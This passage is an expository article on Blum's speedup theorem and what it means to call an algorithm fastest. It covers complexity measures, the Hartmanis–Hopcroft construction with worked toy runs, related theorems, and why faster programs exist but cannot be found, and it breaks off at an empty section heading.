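# Blum's speedup theorem and the limits of claims to a fastest algorithm

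## What it means to call an algorithm the fastest

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or other resources a computation takes. In 1967, Manuel Blum proved that some computable functions have no fastest program. Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter devised algorithms that computer scientists call optimal, which is consistent with Blum's theorem because the claims for those algorithms either restrict the programs they are compared with or allow for some extra running time. "Fastest" can therefore mean different things, and a reader needs to know which meaning is intended to judge such a claim, or the related claim that a system can keep speeding itself up without limit.

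### Functions, programs and running time

A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs but doesn't specify how to compute the outputs. Squaring, for example, pairs 12 with 144. A program is a finite text that a fixed universal machine (a computer able to run any program it receives as text) can run. One program for squaring multiplies n by itself. Another adds the first n odd numbers, which gives the same answer because 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n². For n = 1,000,000, the first program performs one multiplication, while the second performs about a million additions.

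Speed is a property of programs, so Hartmanis and Hopcroft, in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, assign complexity to algorithms rather than functions. A function is computable if some program gives the right output on every input, and every computable function has infinitely many such programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* describes the standard way to construct them, known as padding, in which instructions to add m and then subtract m are appended to any program for the function, for any m.

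Since programs are finite texts, we can also number them all, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. With an alphabet of just a and b, the list begins a, b, aa, ab, ba, bb, so "bb" is text number 5, counting from 0. The numbering skips texts that are not valid programs. φᵢ denotes the function that program number i computes. If program i runs forever on an input, φᵢ has no value there.

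Theorists usually measure running time on a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer in which a control unit with finitely many states reads and writes symbols, one square at a time, on one or more endless tapes. Vadhan (2013), in *Computational Complexity*, defines the machine's running time as a function t(n), the largest number of steps it takes on any input of length n. This measures the worst case, so if a program is fast on most inputs of length 50 but very slow on one, t(50) is the number of steps it takes on the slow one.

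### Why the comparison covers "almost all inputs"

Take two programs for the same function, one with running time 1,000n and the other with running time n².

| Input length n | 1,000n steps | n² steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

Suppose one program takes n² steps on an input of length n, and another takes 1,000n. The first is faster when n is below 1,000, and at n = 10 it is a hundred times faster. The second is faster when n is above 1,000, and its advantage grows without bound. If "faster" meant faster on every input, neither program would be faster than the other.

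Worse, hardly any program could be the fastest under that strict reading. The reason, given in Vadhan's lecture, is that for any yes-or-no problem a machine can decide, and any length k, some machine answers every input up to length k in the time it takes to read the input, because it stores a table of the answers. Since a longer program can always gain speed this way on finitely many inputs, complexity theorists compare programs on almost all inputs, meaning all but finitely many.

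Under this convention, the finitely many exceptions may include every input anyone will ever use. For example, a program that takes 10¹⁰⁰ · n steps counts as faster than one that takes n² steps, even though it is faster only on inputs longer than 10¹⁰⁰.

Two programs can also be incomparable, for example if one is fast on even numbers and slow on odd ones and the other is the reverse. One can combine such programs by running both and taking whichever result comes first. Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, build a machine with enough tapes to run both side by side. An ordinary processor that alternates between the two takes roughly twice as long as the faster program would on that input, plus the time spent switching. Extra time spent simulating, scheduling or switching between programs is called overhead.

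### Why the comparison needs an allowance

Even with the finite exceptions set aside, an exact count of steps is too fine a measure. Hartmanis and Stearns showed how to turn almost any Turing machine into one that takes half as many steps. The new machine stores each pair of neighbouring tape symbols in one square, as a single new symbol, and its control unit holds the symbols around the point where the old machine is working. These include every symbol that the old machine's next two steps can read or change, so the new machine can carry out both steps at once. Repeating the construction gives a quarter of the steps, then an eighth.

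In the version Vadhan works through, the new machine first copies the input into compressed form, in blocks of c symbols, which takes n + n/c steps. It then simulates every c steps of the old machine in 8 steps, four to look at the neighbouring squares and four to rewrite them. If the old machine takes n² steps, the input has length 10,000 and c is 1,000, then the old machine takes 100,000,000 steps and the new one takes 10,000 + 10 + 800,000 = 810,010.

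This speedup requires a larger machine. A tape that used two symbols now uses 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits, and the control unit needs instructions for all of them. The theory does not count this increase in size, because a single machine handles inputs of unbounded size. Vadhan compares the change to moving from 8-bit to 64-bit processors, and concludes that a theory of this kind cannot be sensitive to constant factors.

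Small inputs complicate this linear speedup theorem too. *Multitape Alphabet Enlargement*, a computer-checked proof of the theorem, gives explicit bounds. For a machine that takes at most 3n steps, the construction reduces the bound to 1.1n + 52, and a bound of 1.1n holds only for inputs longer than 5,720 symbols. The proof includes a counterexample showing that the added constant cannot simply be dropped.

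It follows that "no program takes fewer steps than this one" is nearly always false of Turing machines. A useful claim must allow for at least a constant factor. In the usual notation, g = O(f) means that for some constants c and n₀, g(n) ≤ c · f(n) for all n ≥ n₀. Here c allows for the constant factor, and n₀ for the finite exceptions.

### Diagonalization and the halting problem

Most impossibility results in this field come from diagonalization, which takes a list of functions and builds a new function that differs from each of them on at least one input. The three functions below begin one such list.

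| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₀(x) = 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| g₁(x) = x² | 0 | **1** | 4 |
| g₂(x) = 2x + 1 | 1 | 3 | **5** |

The function δ(x) = gₓ(x) + 1 adds 1 to each entry on the diagonal, so it begins 1, 2, 6. It differs from g₀ at input 0, from g₁ at input 1, and so on, so it is not on the list. Suppose the list is computable, meaning that some program prints it item by item, possibly without end, and suppose each item is a program that halts on every input. Then δ is also computable, because one can find program x, run it on x and add 1. Hence any computable list that covers every computable function must include at least one program that runs forever on some input.

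Alan Turing's halting problem is to decide, for any program i and input n, whether program i ever stops on n. No program can do this. Suppose a program H could. Then we could write a program G that, on input x, uses H to check whether program x stops on input x. G loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. G has some number g in the list of all programs. When G runs on input g, it stops exactly when H outputs that it doesn't, so H is wrong about G.

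A general method for deciding whether a program halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes a Turing machine with only 25 states that goes through the even numbers and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, so it halts only if the conjecture is false. Running a machine shows whether it halts only if it does halt, and even tiny machines can take a long time to do so. Among five-state machines with two symbols, started on a blank tape, the longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps, and establishing that number required analyzing 181,385,789 machines.

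By a similar argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as Rice's theorem, no program can decide in general whether a given program computes a given function, such as multiplication. Someone looking for faster programs for a function therefore doesn't even have a mechanical test that can always determine whether a candidate is correct.

### Blum's two axioms

Blum wanted results about complexity that did not depend on the machine or the resource being measured. He defined a complexity measure as any way of assigning numbers to program runs that satisfies two axioms. Φᵢ(n) denotes the complexity of running program i on input n, where n is now the input itself, coded as a number, rather than its length.

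1. Φᵢ(n) has a value exactly when φᵢ(n) has one. In words, a run has a cost if and only if it ends.
2. Some program decides, for every i, n and m, whether Φᵢ(n) = m. In words, one can always check a proposed cost.

Running time satisfies both conditions. A run that stops has taken a definite number of steps, and we can check whether a program takes exactly m steps by running it for m steps and seeing whether it stops on the last one.

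Memory, counted as tape squares used, takes more care because a machine can loop forever within a few squares. Meyer and Fischer (1972), in *Computational speed-up by effective operators*, treat the memory used by such a run as undefined, which satisfies the first axiom. The second axiom holds because a machine confined to a fixed number of squares can be in only finitely many situations. A one-tape machine with 5 states and 2 symbols, confined to 10 squares, can be in at most 5 × 10 × 2¹⁰ = 51,200 situations. If it is still running inside those squares after 51,200 steps, it has repeated a situation and will never stop. So a checker only has to run the machine until it halts, leaves the permitted squares or repeats a situation.

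Hartmanis and Hopcroft give two examples of measures that each break one axiom. One assigns 0 to every program on every input. It satisfies the second axiom, because a proposed value is right exactly when it is 0, but it breaks the first, because runs that never end also get a value. The other assigns 0 to every run that ends and no value to the rest. It satisfies the first axiom but breaks the second, because a program that could check whether the value is 0 would solve the halting problem.

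Though they look weak, the axioms are enough to prove that for any computable function f, however large, there is a function whose every program has complexity greater than f(n) on infinitely many inputs n. Hartmanis and Hopcroft construct such a function by diagonalization. They assign each input to a program so that every program gets infinitely many inputs. At input n, they check whether the assigned program has complexity at most f(n), which the second axiom makes possible. If it does, the first axiom guarantees that the program has an output, and the new function's value is that output plus 1. Otherwise the value is 0. Any program for the new function must exceed f(n) on every input n assigned to it, since otherwise its output there would have to equal itself plus 1.

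### Proof, soundness and Gödel's second theorem

Some claims of optimality compare an algorithm only with algorithms that have a proof of correctness, so they need an exact definition of "proof". These proofs are written in a formal system, which consists of axioms and rules of inference explicit enough for a program to check whether any given text is a proof. For instance, a short formal proof from the rules of arithmetic shows that a program computing n + n and a program computing 2 × n always give the same result. A program that checks all texts in order and prints the theorem proved by each valid proof will eventually print each theorem of the system.

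A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves no false statement, which is a stronger condition. Often it is enough to require soundness for statements of one kind, such as "program i halts on input n".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*). Suppose a program goes through all the proofs of ZF, a standard system of set theory, and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the program runs forever, but ZF cannot prove this because that would prove ZF consistent. A Turing machine whose halting ZF cannot settle need not be large. Yedidia and Aaronson built one with 7,910 states in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of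 Set Theory* (2016), and the bbchallenge wiki's *Logical independence* lists one with 230 states, dated 19 October 2026.

The same program shows that a consistent system can be unsound. If ZF is consistent, it cannot refute the axiom that the search halts, so adding that axiom to ZF gives a consistent system. But the axiom is false, so the new system is unsound.

Gödel's theorem concerns what a system can prove about itself, and a different system may well prove that ZF is consistent.

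### Speedups and near-optimal programs

Two definitions can now be exact. Let r be a computable function, and let programs i and j compute the same function. Program j is an r-speedup of program i if

r(Φⱼ(n)) ≤ Φᵢ(n) for almost all n.

Applying r to the new program's resource use gives a value no larger than the old program's resource use. With r(m) = 2m, the new program uses at most half as much. With r(m) = 2ᵐ, the new program takes at most 20 steps where the old one takes 1,048,576. *Favorite Theorems* (2005) has a slightly more general version, in which r may depend on the input as well as on resource use.

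A function is speedable if, for a stated large r, every program for it has an r-speedup. The r must be large because the packing trick gives every Turing machine whose running time grows faster than n an r-speedup for r(m) = 2m. That speedup reflects the freedom to enlarge the machine more than any property of the function.

Given an overhead function h, a program i is near-optimal if no program j for the same function satisfies h(Φⱼ(n)) < Φᵢ(n) for almost all n. Suppose h(m) = 5m and the best rival takes n² steps. A program that takes 4n² steps passes this test against that rival, but one that takes n³ steps fails, since 5n² is less than n³ for every n above 5. Hartmanis and Hopcroft call such programs "h-best" and show that, for a suitable h, many functions have them in every complexity measure.

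Under this definition, a rival that is vastly faster only on the even numbers does not disqualify program i, because the even numbers are not almost all numbers. Some theorems establish a stronger property, that a program stays within the overhead of each rival on almost all inputs. Anyone who calls an algorithm the fastest should say which property they mean.

### What a claim to be fastest has to fix

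A claim that an algorithm is the fastest is not definitely true or false until it specifies the problem, how speed is measured, how large a difference in speed to ignore, and which algorithms are being compared. Merge sort, which sorts a list by sorting its two halves and merging them, shows how each choice affects whether the claim is true.

The problem here is to sort any list of n items. Sorting lists that are already nearly in order is a different problem, which has faster methods. The definition of a problem should also specify whether each input has one correct output, as with a function, or several acceptable ones.

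Cost here means the number of comparisons between items in the worst case. Counting memory squares instead could rank the algorithms differently. Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove that any two complexity measures bound each other through some computable function, which lets very large speedups carry over from one measure to another. But that function may be huge, so a claim about constant factors, or even about n² against n³, may not hold under another measure.

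A claim that an algorithm is the fastest also needs an allowance for how much another algorithm might improve on it. On a list of 1,000 items, merge sort makes at most 8,977 comparisons, while every method that sorts by comparing items needs at least 8,530 on some list of that length. No such method can improve on merge sort's worst case by more than about 5 percent, so at this length it is safe to call merge sort "fastest, give or take 5 percent", but not "fastest" without the allowance. An allowance also has to cover the finite exceptions, and anyone who plans to run the program will want to know how large they get.

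The figure of 8,530 applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. If the items are whole numbers from 1 to 100, a program can count how often each number occurs and print the numbers in order, without comparing any item with another. This program is not a counterexample to the claim for merge sort, because that claim covers only sorting by comparison. Other claims might cover every program that computes the function, or only programs whose correctness has a proof in some fixed formal system. A claim of the second kind excludes any correct program that lacks such a proof, however fast it is.

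## Blum's theorem: a function whose every program can be beaten

A claim that an algorithm is the fastest can specify the problem, the resource measured, the allowance and the competing algorithms and still be false, because the function may have no near-optimal program. Blum's speedup theorem shows that such functions exist for every allowance.

### What the theorem states

For every computable function r there is a computable function f with the following property. For every program i that computes f, there is a program j that also computes f and satisfies

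r(Φⱼ(n)) ≤ Φᵢ(n) for almost all n.

In other words, every program for f has an r-speedup. The theorem holds in every complexity measure. In *Fundamentals of Computing*, Levin (2020) states it for functions whose only values are 0 and 1, so f can be hard to compute even when its outputs are short.

The function r is chosen first, for example r(t) = t² or r(t) = 2ᵗ, and the theorem then guarantees a function f for that r. The speedup applies to every program i for f, including those not yet written, and the faster program j may depend on i.

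Changing the order of the quantifiers gives false statements. No single program j can be an r-speedup of every program for f, because it would have to be an r-speedup of itself, which is impossible when r(m) > m. Nor can one function f have an r-speedup for every r, at least if Φⱼ(n) ≥ n for every program j, as van Emde Boas (1975) generally assumes in *Ten Years of Speedup*. Take any program i for f, and let r(m) be 1 more than the largest of Φᵢ(0), …, Φᵢ(m). If Φᵢ(n) = n³, for instance, then r(m) = m³ + 1. Since any program j for f has Φⱼ(n) ≥ n, r(Φⱼ(n)) is greater than Φᵢ(n), so program i has no r-speedup. Calling a function speedable therefore means little unless r is specified.

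With r(t) = 2ᵗ, the inequality becomes Φⱼ(n) ≤ log₂ Φᵢ(n). Program j also computes f, so it has an r-speedup too, with complexity at most log₂ log₂ Φᵢ(n). Hartmanis and Hopcroft point out that this step can be repeated any number of times. Where the original program takes 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps, the next three take at most 65,536, 16 and 4. The speedups cannot continue forever at a single input, because complexities are whole numbers. Each speedup has its own finite set of exceptions, and every input eventually falls into one of these sets.

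Blum began working on the subject as a graduate student, according to *Favorite Theorems*. His axioms drew on work by Michael Rabin, who had made the first attempt to treat the difficulty of computations axiomatically. Blum's proof used the recursion theorem, which lets one write a program as though it had access to its own text. Van Emde Boas thought the recursion theorem tended to obscure the idea in published proofs, and considered the proof that Hartmanis and Hopcroft published without it in 1971 the notable exception. By then the P versus NP problem was drawing attention away from abstract complexity and towards problems that machines can solve in polynomial time.

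### The construction

Hartmanis and Hopcroft measure cost in memory. Let Lᵢ(n) be the number of tape cells that program i uses on input n, with programs numbered from 1. We may assume that r is strictly increasing and that r(m) is at least m², because a speedup by a larger function is also a speedup by a smaller one. Define

h(1) = 1 and h(n) = r(h(n − 1)) + 1.

Each term is greater than r applied to the term before it. So if one program uses h(n) cells and another uses h(n − 1), the second is an r-speedup of the first.

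The function f comes from a diagonalization that deals with each program at most once. Set f(1) = 0. At each later input n:

1. For each program i from 1 to n − 1 that we have not yet cancelled, check whether it halts on input n using fewer than h(n − i) cells.
2. If any program does, take the one with the lowest number i, set f(n) = φᵢ(n) + 1, and cancel program i.
3. If none does, set f(n) = 0.

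Cancelling program i means making f differ from it at n, so no cancelled program computes f. Memory satisfies Blum's second axiom, so every check ends and f is computable. Low-numbered programs have the highest limits. At input 100, program 1 avoids cancellation only if it uses at least h(99) cells, while program 50 needs only h(50).

Now suppose that program i computes f. Then we never cancel it. If it uses fewer than h(n − i) cells on some input n greater than i, it is a candidate for cancellation, so we must cancel a lower-numbered program instead. There are only i − 1 lower-numbered programs, and we cancel each at most once. So program i stays below its limit on at most i − 1 of these inputs, and Lᵢ(n) ≥ h(n − i) for almost all n.

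The other half of the proof shows that f has programs that use little memory. A program that computes f(n) directly from the definition has to replay every stage up to n to find out which programs earlier stages cancelled. Checking program 1 takes the most memory, because its limit is h(n − 1). But for any fixed k, a finite table can record whether we ever cancel each of programs 1 to k and, if so, at which input and with what value of f. A program that contains this table only has to simulate programs from k + 1 upwards, whose limits are at most h(n − k − 1). Simulation takes some extra memory, but Hartmanis and Hopcroft show that h(n − k) cells are enough for almost all n.

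Together, the two halves prove the theorem. If program 40 computes f, it uses at least h(n − 40) cells on almost all inputs. A program with a table for programs 1 to 41 uses at most h(n − 41), and r(h(n − 41)) is less than h(n − 40). The new program also has a number, probably an enormous one because the table makes its text long, so a program with a larger table beats it. The right table exists for every k, but no general method can compute it.

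### A toy run with r(t) = t²

With r(t) = t², h(1) to h(6) are 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330. At input 6, the limits for programs 1 to 5 are h(5) down to h(1), or 677, 26, 5, 2 and 1. Suppose the first five programs behave as follows.

| Program | Cells used on input n | Output | Limit at input 6 | Input at which we cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ever more, without halting | none | 677 | never |
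| 2 | 20 | 3 | 26 | 6 |
| 3 | n | n | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | n² | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Up to input 5 no program is below its limit, so f is 0. At input 6, program 2 uses 20 cells, below its limit of 26, and program 4 uses 1 cell, below its limit of 2. We cancel program 2, the lower-numbered of the two, and set f(6) = 3 + 1 = 4. At input 7 every program's limit rises to the next value of h. Program 3 uses 7 cells, below its new limit of 26, so we cancel it and set f(7) = 7 + 1 = 8. Program 4 is also below its limit at input 7, but we don't cancel it until input 8, where we set f(8) = 0 + 1 = 1.

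Without a table, computing f(6) takes 677 cells because of program 1. That program never halts, but we can only check that it doesn't halt within its limit by running it until it has filled all 677. The same check takes 458,330 cells at input 7 and 210,066,388,901 at input 8. A table with the single entry "program 1: never cancelled" makes the check unnecessary. The highest limit left to check is then 26 at each of these three inputs. It belongs to program 2 at input 6, program 3 at input 7 and program 4 at input 8, because by then we have cancelled the programs between program 1 and the one being checked.

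An entry for program 2 saves much less, because a program that replays the stages finds the cancellation at stage 6 and doesn't simulate program 2 after that. The lasting savings come from entries for programs that we never cancel, which include every program for f. Each stays on the list, and checking program i takes up to h(n − i) cells at every later input unless a table makes the check unnecessary.

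The toy run ignores several technical conventions that the proof needs:

- Hartmanis and Hopcroft number the machines so that machine i has at most i different tape symbols. A simulator with a fixed alphabet may then need up to i cells for each cell of machine i, or i · h(n − i) in all. With a table for programs 1 to k, this is at most h(n − k) for almost all n. For program 2 at input 6 it is 2 × 26 = 52, which is well under 677.
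- They modify the machines so that none runs forever within a fixed stretch of tape. A simulation therefore either halts or reaches its limit.
- They require each machine to use more cells than the length of its own description. Any machine that stays below its limit then has a description that fits within the limit.
- They choose r so that a machine can mark out exactly h(n) cells without using more.

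The simulator must also store its list of cancelled programs, which would not fit into 26 cells at input 6, so the saving in the toy run is guaranteed only at much larger inputs. The simulation overhead can raise the total from h(n − k − 1) to h(n − k), so the table must extend one program past the one it is meant to beat.

### The same proof for running time

The proof is simpler for memory than for running time, because a simulator can reuse the same cells for each simulation, while the times of all the simulations add up. In a blog post that adapts the proof in Dexter Kozen's textbook *Theory of Computation*, Sheffield deals with the added time by choosing limits that are very far apart. On inputs of length n, program i has a limit of 2^(2ⁿ⁻ⁱ) steps, so each program's limit is the square root of the previous program's.

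At length 6, the limits for programs 1 to 6 are 4,294,967,296, 65,536, 256, 16, 4 and 2. Their sum is 4,295,033,110, so nearly all the time goes to program 1. Putting program 1 in a table reduces the sum to 65,814. Simulating a step usually takes more than one step, but this overhead is small compared with the effect of taking a square root, and putting one more program in the table saves more time than the overhead adds. So for any program that solves this problem, there is another that takes at most about the square root of its running time on almost all inputs.

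### From memory to every complexity measure

The proof for memory yields the theorem for every other complexity measure, because any two measures bound each other through a computable function. To construct this function R(n, m) for memory and another measure Φ, we find the programs numbered up to n whose cost on input n is exactly m in at least one of the two measures. Blum's axioms let us do this by a finite check. These runs all end, so we can also compute their costs in the other measure, and we let R(n, m) be the largest cost we find. Program i is among those checked at every input n ≥ i, so if its cost on such an input is m in one measure, its cost in the other is at most R(n, m). If costs grow faster than n, a strictly increasing function R(m) of the cost alone is enough.

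Now suppose that we want an r-speedup in the measure Φ. We construct f in the memory measure, but with the much larger function R(r(R(m))) in place of r. For every program i for f there is then a program j with R(r(R(Lⱼ(n)))) ≤ Lᵢ(n) for almost all n. Leaving out the n, this gives

R(r(Φⱼ)) ≤ R(r(R(Lⱼ))) ≤ Lᵢ ≤ R(Φᵢ).

Since R is strictly increasing, it follows that r(Φⱼ) ≤ Φᵢ, which is the speedup we wanted.

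The construction may need an enormous speedup in memory to guarantee a modest one in time. If R(m) were 2ᵐ and we wanted r(t) = t², the memory construction would have to use the speedup function 2^(4ᵐ), which is 65,536 at m = 2 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ at m = 3. It can use such a function only because the theorem allows any computable speedup function.

### Two computers

Hartmanis and Hopcroft use the theorem to compare two imaginary computers. One has a rich set of operations and performs an astronomical number of them per second. The other has only a few of these operations and takes a hundred years to perform each one. Both can compute every computable function.

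The number of seconds that a program takes on each computer is a complexity measure. Write Fᵢ(n) for the time program i takes on the fast computer and Sᵢ(n) for its time on the slow one. Some computable function g converts one into the other, so that Sᵢ(n) ≤ g(Fᵢ(n)) for almost all n. The function g grows enormously, but we can choose an r that is larger still and a function f for which every program has an r-speedup on the fast computer. If someone runs program i on the fast computer, there is a program j for f with

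Sⱼ(n) ≤ g(Fⱼ(n)) < r(Fⱼ(n)) ≤ Fᵢ(n) for almost all n.

So the slow computer running program j finishes before the fast computer running program i. The fast computer would also be quicker with program j, but then a third program on the slow computer would beat it. For this f, the slow computer can match any running time that the fast one achieves, except on finitely many inputs.

Those exceptions include every input on which program i takes the fast computer a century or less, because a single operation takes the slow computer a hundred years. Hartmanis and Hopcroft add that there is no effective way to find the slow computer's program.

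### Why the time hierarchy theorem still holds

By the time hierarchy theorem, machines with more time can solve more problems. In Hartmanis and Hopcroft's version, if T is the running time of some multitape Turing machine and s is a time bound for which s(n) · log s(n) divided by T(n) tends to 0, then some problem is solvable in time T but not in time s. For example, some problem is solvable in time 2ⁿ but not in time n¹⁰⁰. This can look incompatible with the existence of a function for which every program with running time t can be replaced by one with running time log t.

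The two theorems are about different functions. The hierarchy theorem shows that for each suitable T, some problem takes nearly that much time. It doesn't imply that every problem has such a T, and Blum's f has none. Some functions need about h(n − 5) cells of memory, but f isn't one of them, since it has programs that use only h(n − 6) cells, h(n − 7) cells and so on.

The hierarchy theorem also applies only to time-constructible bounds, which are roughly those that a machine can compute within the time they allow. *Favorite Theorems* explains that the running time t of a program for f is not time-constructible. Levin makes a related point about a generalized theorem that assigns a computable bound to every computable yes-or-no function, including Blum's. The bound for Blum's function is not constructible, and no program for the function can reach it.

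The gap theorem, which Allan Borodin and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved independently, shows what can happen without constructibility. For any computable r with r(m) ≥ m, there is a computable bound t such that every function computable within r(t(n)) is already computable within t(n). We can find t(n) by searching upward from 1 for a number k such that none of the first n programs has a cost on input n greater than k but at most r(k). For example, suppose r(m) = 10m and the first three programs cost 5, 40 and infinity (the third never halts) on input 3. The cost 5 rules out the numbers from 1 to 4, and the cost 40 rules out those from 5 to 39. The number 40 works because no program costs between 41 and 400. The search always ends because n programs can rule out only finitely many numbers.

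Hartmanis and Hopcroft also use the gap theorem to show that, for infinitely many time bounds, the slow computer and the fast one compute the same functions within the bound. The slow computer can do this without better programs, because each program's running time falls into the gap on at most finitely many inputs.

### Functions that do have near-optimal programs

*Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) describes the construction of Blum's f as artificial. Blum also proved that other functions allow hardly any speedup.

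Hartmanis and Hopcroft's argument starts with a program i that halts on every input and has a sufficiently large running time Φᵢ. With Φᵢ as the bound, the diagonalization that produces functions with arbitrarily long running times gives a function whose every program takes longer than Φᵢ(n) on infinitely many inputs. The construction itself doesn't take much longer than that. It finds the time limit by running program i and counting its steps, and its total running time is at most R(Φᵢ(n)), where R is an increasing computable function that depends only on the complexity measure.

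The resulting program is near-optimal with overhead R. If a rival j satisfied R(Φⱼ(n)) < R(Φᵢ(n)) for almost all n, then Φⱼ(n) would be below Φᵢ(n) for almost all n, which the construction rules out. The same R works for every sufficiently large running time, so every complexity measure has many functions with near-optimal programs. These functions can be arbitrarily complex, so high complexity does not indicate that a function is speedable.

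Levin gives the example of deciding whether a fixed universal machine halts on an input of length n within 2ⁿ steps. Running the machine solves the problem in roughly 2ⁿ steps, and no program can solve it in a time that becomes a vanishing fraction of 2ⁿ as n grows. A program could still answer quickly on infinitely many easy inputs, such as those on which the machine obviously halts at once.

Rabin's compression theorem, in the version Levin proves, rules out this possibility. For every constructible bound b, there is a function P that some program computes using resources proportional to b(x), while every program for P uses at least some constant fraction of b(x) on every input. The value P(x) is, roughly, the first number that no short program can produce from x using far less than b(x). A program that computed P with far fewer resources would be a short program producing that number,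 contradicting how P(x) was chosen.

### Speedups that grow with the function

Blum's theorem fixes r before it supplies f, so the cost of f may be so high that a speedup by r looks small beside it. Meyer and Fischer generalized the theorem to total effective operators, which are procedures that take a whole cost function and return another one. An operator can therefore demand more of the faster program when the function is more expensive. One of them composes the cost function with itself, so that the faster program satisfies

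Φⱼ(Φⱼ(n)) ≤ Φᵢ(n) for almost all n.

If Φⱼ(n) were 2ⁿ, Φᵢ(n) would have to be at least 2^(2ⁿ), and if Φⱼ(n) were 2^(2ⁿ), Φᵢ(n) would have to be at least 2^(2^(2ⁿ)).

The limits in the toy run are too close together for this. At input 6, program 1's limit is 677 and program 2's is 26. Applying program 2's limit function again, this time to 26, gives h(24), which is vastly more than 677.

Van Emde Boas defines a complexity sequence for f to explain what a better choice of limits has to achieve. This is a sequence of functions p₁, p₂, … with two properties. For every p in the sequence, some program for f has complexity no higher than p on almost all inputs. And every program for f has complexity at least as high as some p in the sequence on almost all inputs. In Hartmanis and Hopcroft's proof, the sequence is h(n − 1), h(n − 2), h(n − 3) and so on, which are shifts of a single function. Meyer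 and Fischer allow the limits to come from a program with two inputs, k and n, which lets them space the limits much more widely.

For a suitable function R, every program for the resulting function f has complexity at least R(n) on almost all inputs, and some program has complexity at most R applied n times to n. With R(n) = 2ⁿ, the upper bound at n = 3 is 2^(2^(2³)), or 2²⁵⁶.

Some speedable functions take much less time to compute. Van Emde Boas describes a result by Schnorr and Stumpf for functions that take only the values 0 and 1 and may be undefined on some inputs. It shows that even a program whose running time on input x is only slightly more than log x, about the length of x written out, can sometimes be sped up by more than a constant factor. But these speedups are far smaller than the exponential ones above.

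### A computer-checked proof

*The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework* (Asperti, 2015) gives a proof checked with the proof assistant Matita. Its construction differs slightly from Hartmanis and Hopcroft's. At each input, it cancels every program that is below its limit and sets f to 1 more than the largest output among those programs. In the toy run, this would cancel programs 2 and 4 together at input 6 and set f(6) to 1 + 3 = 4. Since no cancellation is delayed, a program i that computes f can't be below its limit on any input greater than i.

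In a measure such as running time, the limits have to be high enough to cover the cost of the construction, but this cost depends on the limits. Traditional proofs deal with the circularity by using the recursion theorem. Asperti's observation is that the exact cost isn't necessary and any upper bound on it will do. One can define such a bound step by step. For a program whose table covers the first u programs, let H(u, x) = 1 if x ≤ u, and otherwise

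H(u, x) = (x − u)² · s(x, x, r(H(u + 1, x))),

where s(i, x, b) is the cost of simulating program i on input x with limit b. The factor (x − u)² allows for every combination of a program and an earlier input that the construction may have to check. If simulation had no overhead, so that s(i, x, b) = b, and r(t) were t², the bound would be 1, 1, 4, 144 and 331,776 for x − u = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Avoiding the recursion theorem also allows a proof that f is primitive recursive whenever r is. Primitive recursive functions are those computable using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. Speedable functions therefore exist even in this restricted class, which contains practically all the functions people compute in everyday work. Asperti notes that Meyer and Fischer had already stated a similar result for memory, but without a proof.

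The proof assistant Matita checked only a "pseudo-speedup" version of the theorem, in which the faster program agrees with f on almost all inputs but may give wrong answers on the rest. The full theorem follows easily by adding a table of the correct answers for those inputs, but Matita didn't check that step. The proof also relies on axioms about the resources that basic operations use, and Asperti notes that someone still has to validate these axioms against a concrete model of computation.

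Asperti did not find a constructive proof of the final step, meaning one that shows how to compute whatever it claims exists. Even the pseudo-speedup proof required a compromise. For any u, the construction eventually stops cancelling any of the first u programs, but the input after which it stops cannot be computed in advance. Asperti instead proved the weaker statement that it would be contradictory for such cancellations to go on forever.

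## Why the faster program exists but cannot be found

Blum's proof shows that the right table exists for every k, but it doesn't show how to fill one in. Each entry records whether the construction of f ever cancels a particular program. If it does, we can find out by computing f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on until the cancellation happens. If it doesn't, the search never ends, because no finite number of inputs without a cancellation rules out a later one.

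### A table that no one can predict

*The speedup theorem*, an unpublished draft (Floyd, 1984), defines the missing information compactly. Let mᵢ be 1 more than the input at which the construction cancels program i, or 0 if it never does. Let v be the largest of m₁, …, mₖ. The construction cancels none of the first k programs from input v onwards, so a program that ignores them on those inputs still computes f. In the toy run with k = 3, the three numbers are 0, 7 and 8, so v is 8.

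The number v exists for every k, but computing it from this definition requires knowing which programs get the value 0. Van Emde Boas found that newcomers to the proof often think it gives a way to find the faster program, because they overlook that it proves only that a good v exists.

Van Emde Boas points out that the table could be a single number, the count of programs among the first k that the construction ever cancels. A program given this count replays the construction and stops checking the first k programs once that many of them have been cancelled. The count is between 0 and k, so the right program is one of k + 1 candidates, all of which we can write down.

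The toy run shows how the candidates differ when k = 3. It uses Asperti's variant of the construction, which cancels programs 2 and 4 together at input 6 and program 3 at input 7.

| Count stored | Inputs with a wrong answer | Last input at which it has to check program 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 and 7 | none |
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | none | 7 |
| 3 | none | no last input |

The candidate with count 1 stops checking after input 6 and so misses the cancellation of program 3. The candidate with count 3 gives only correct answers, but it never stops checking program 1 because a third cancellation never happens. The right count is 2, but we can't choose it without knowing that the construction will never cancel program 1.

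In general, each candidate gives at most k wrong answers. Van Emde Boas describes the candidates as about equally efficient, but this isn't true of those whose count is too high.

### Running a list of programs side by side

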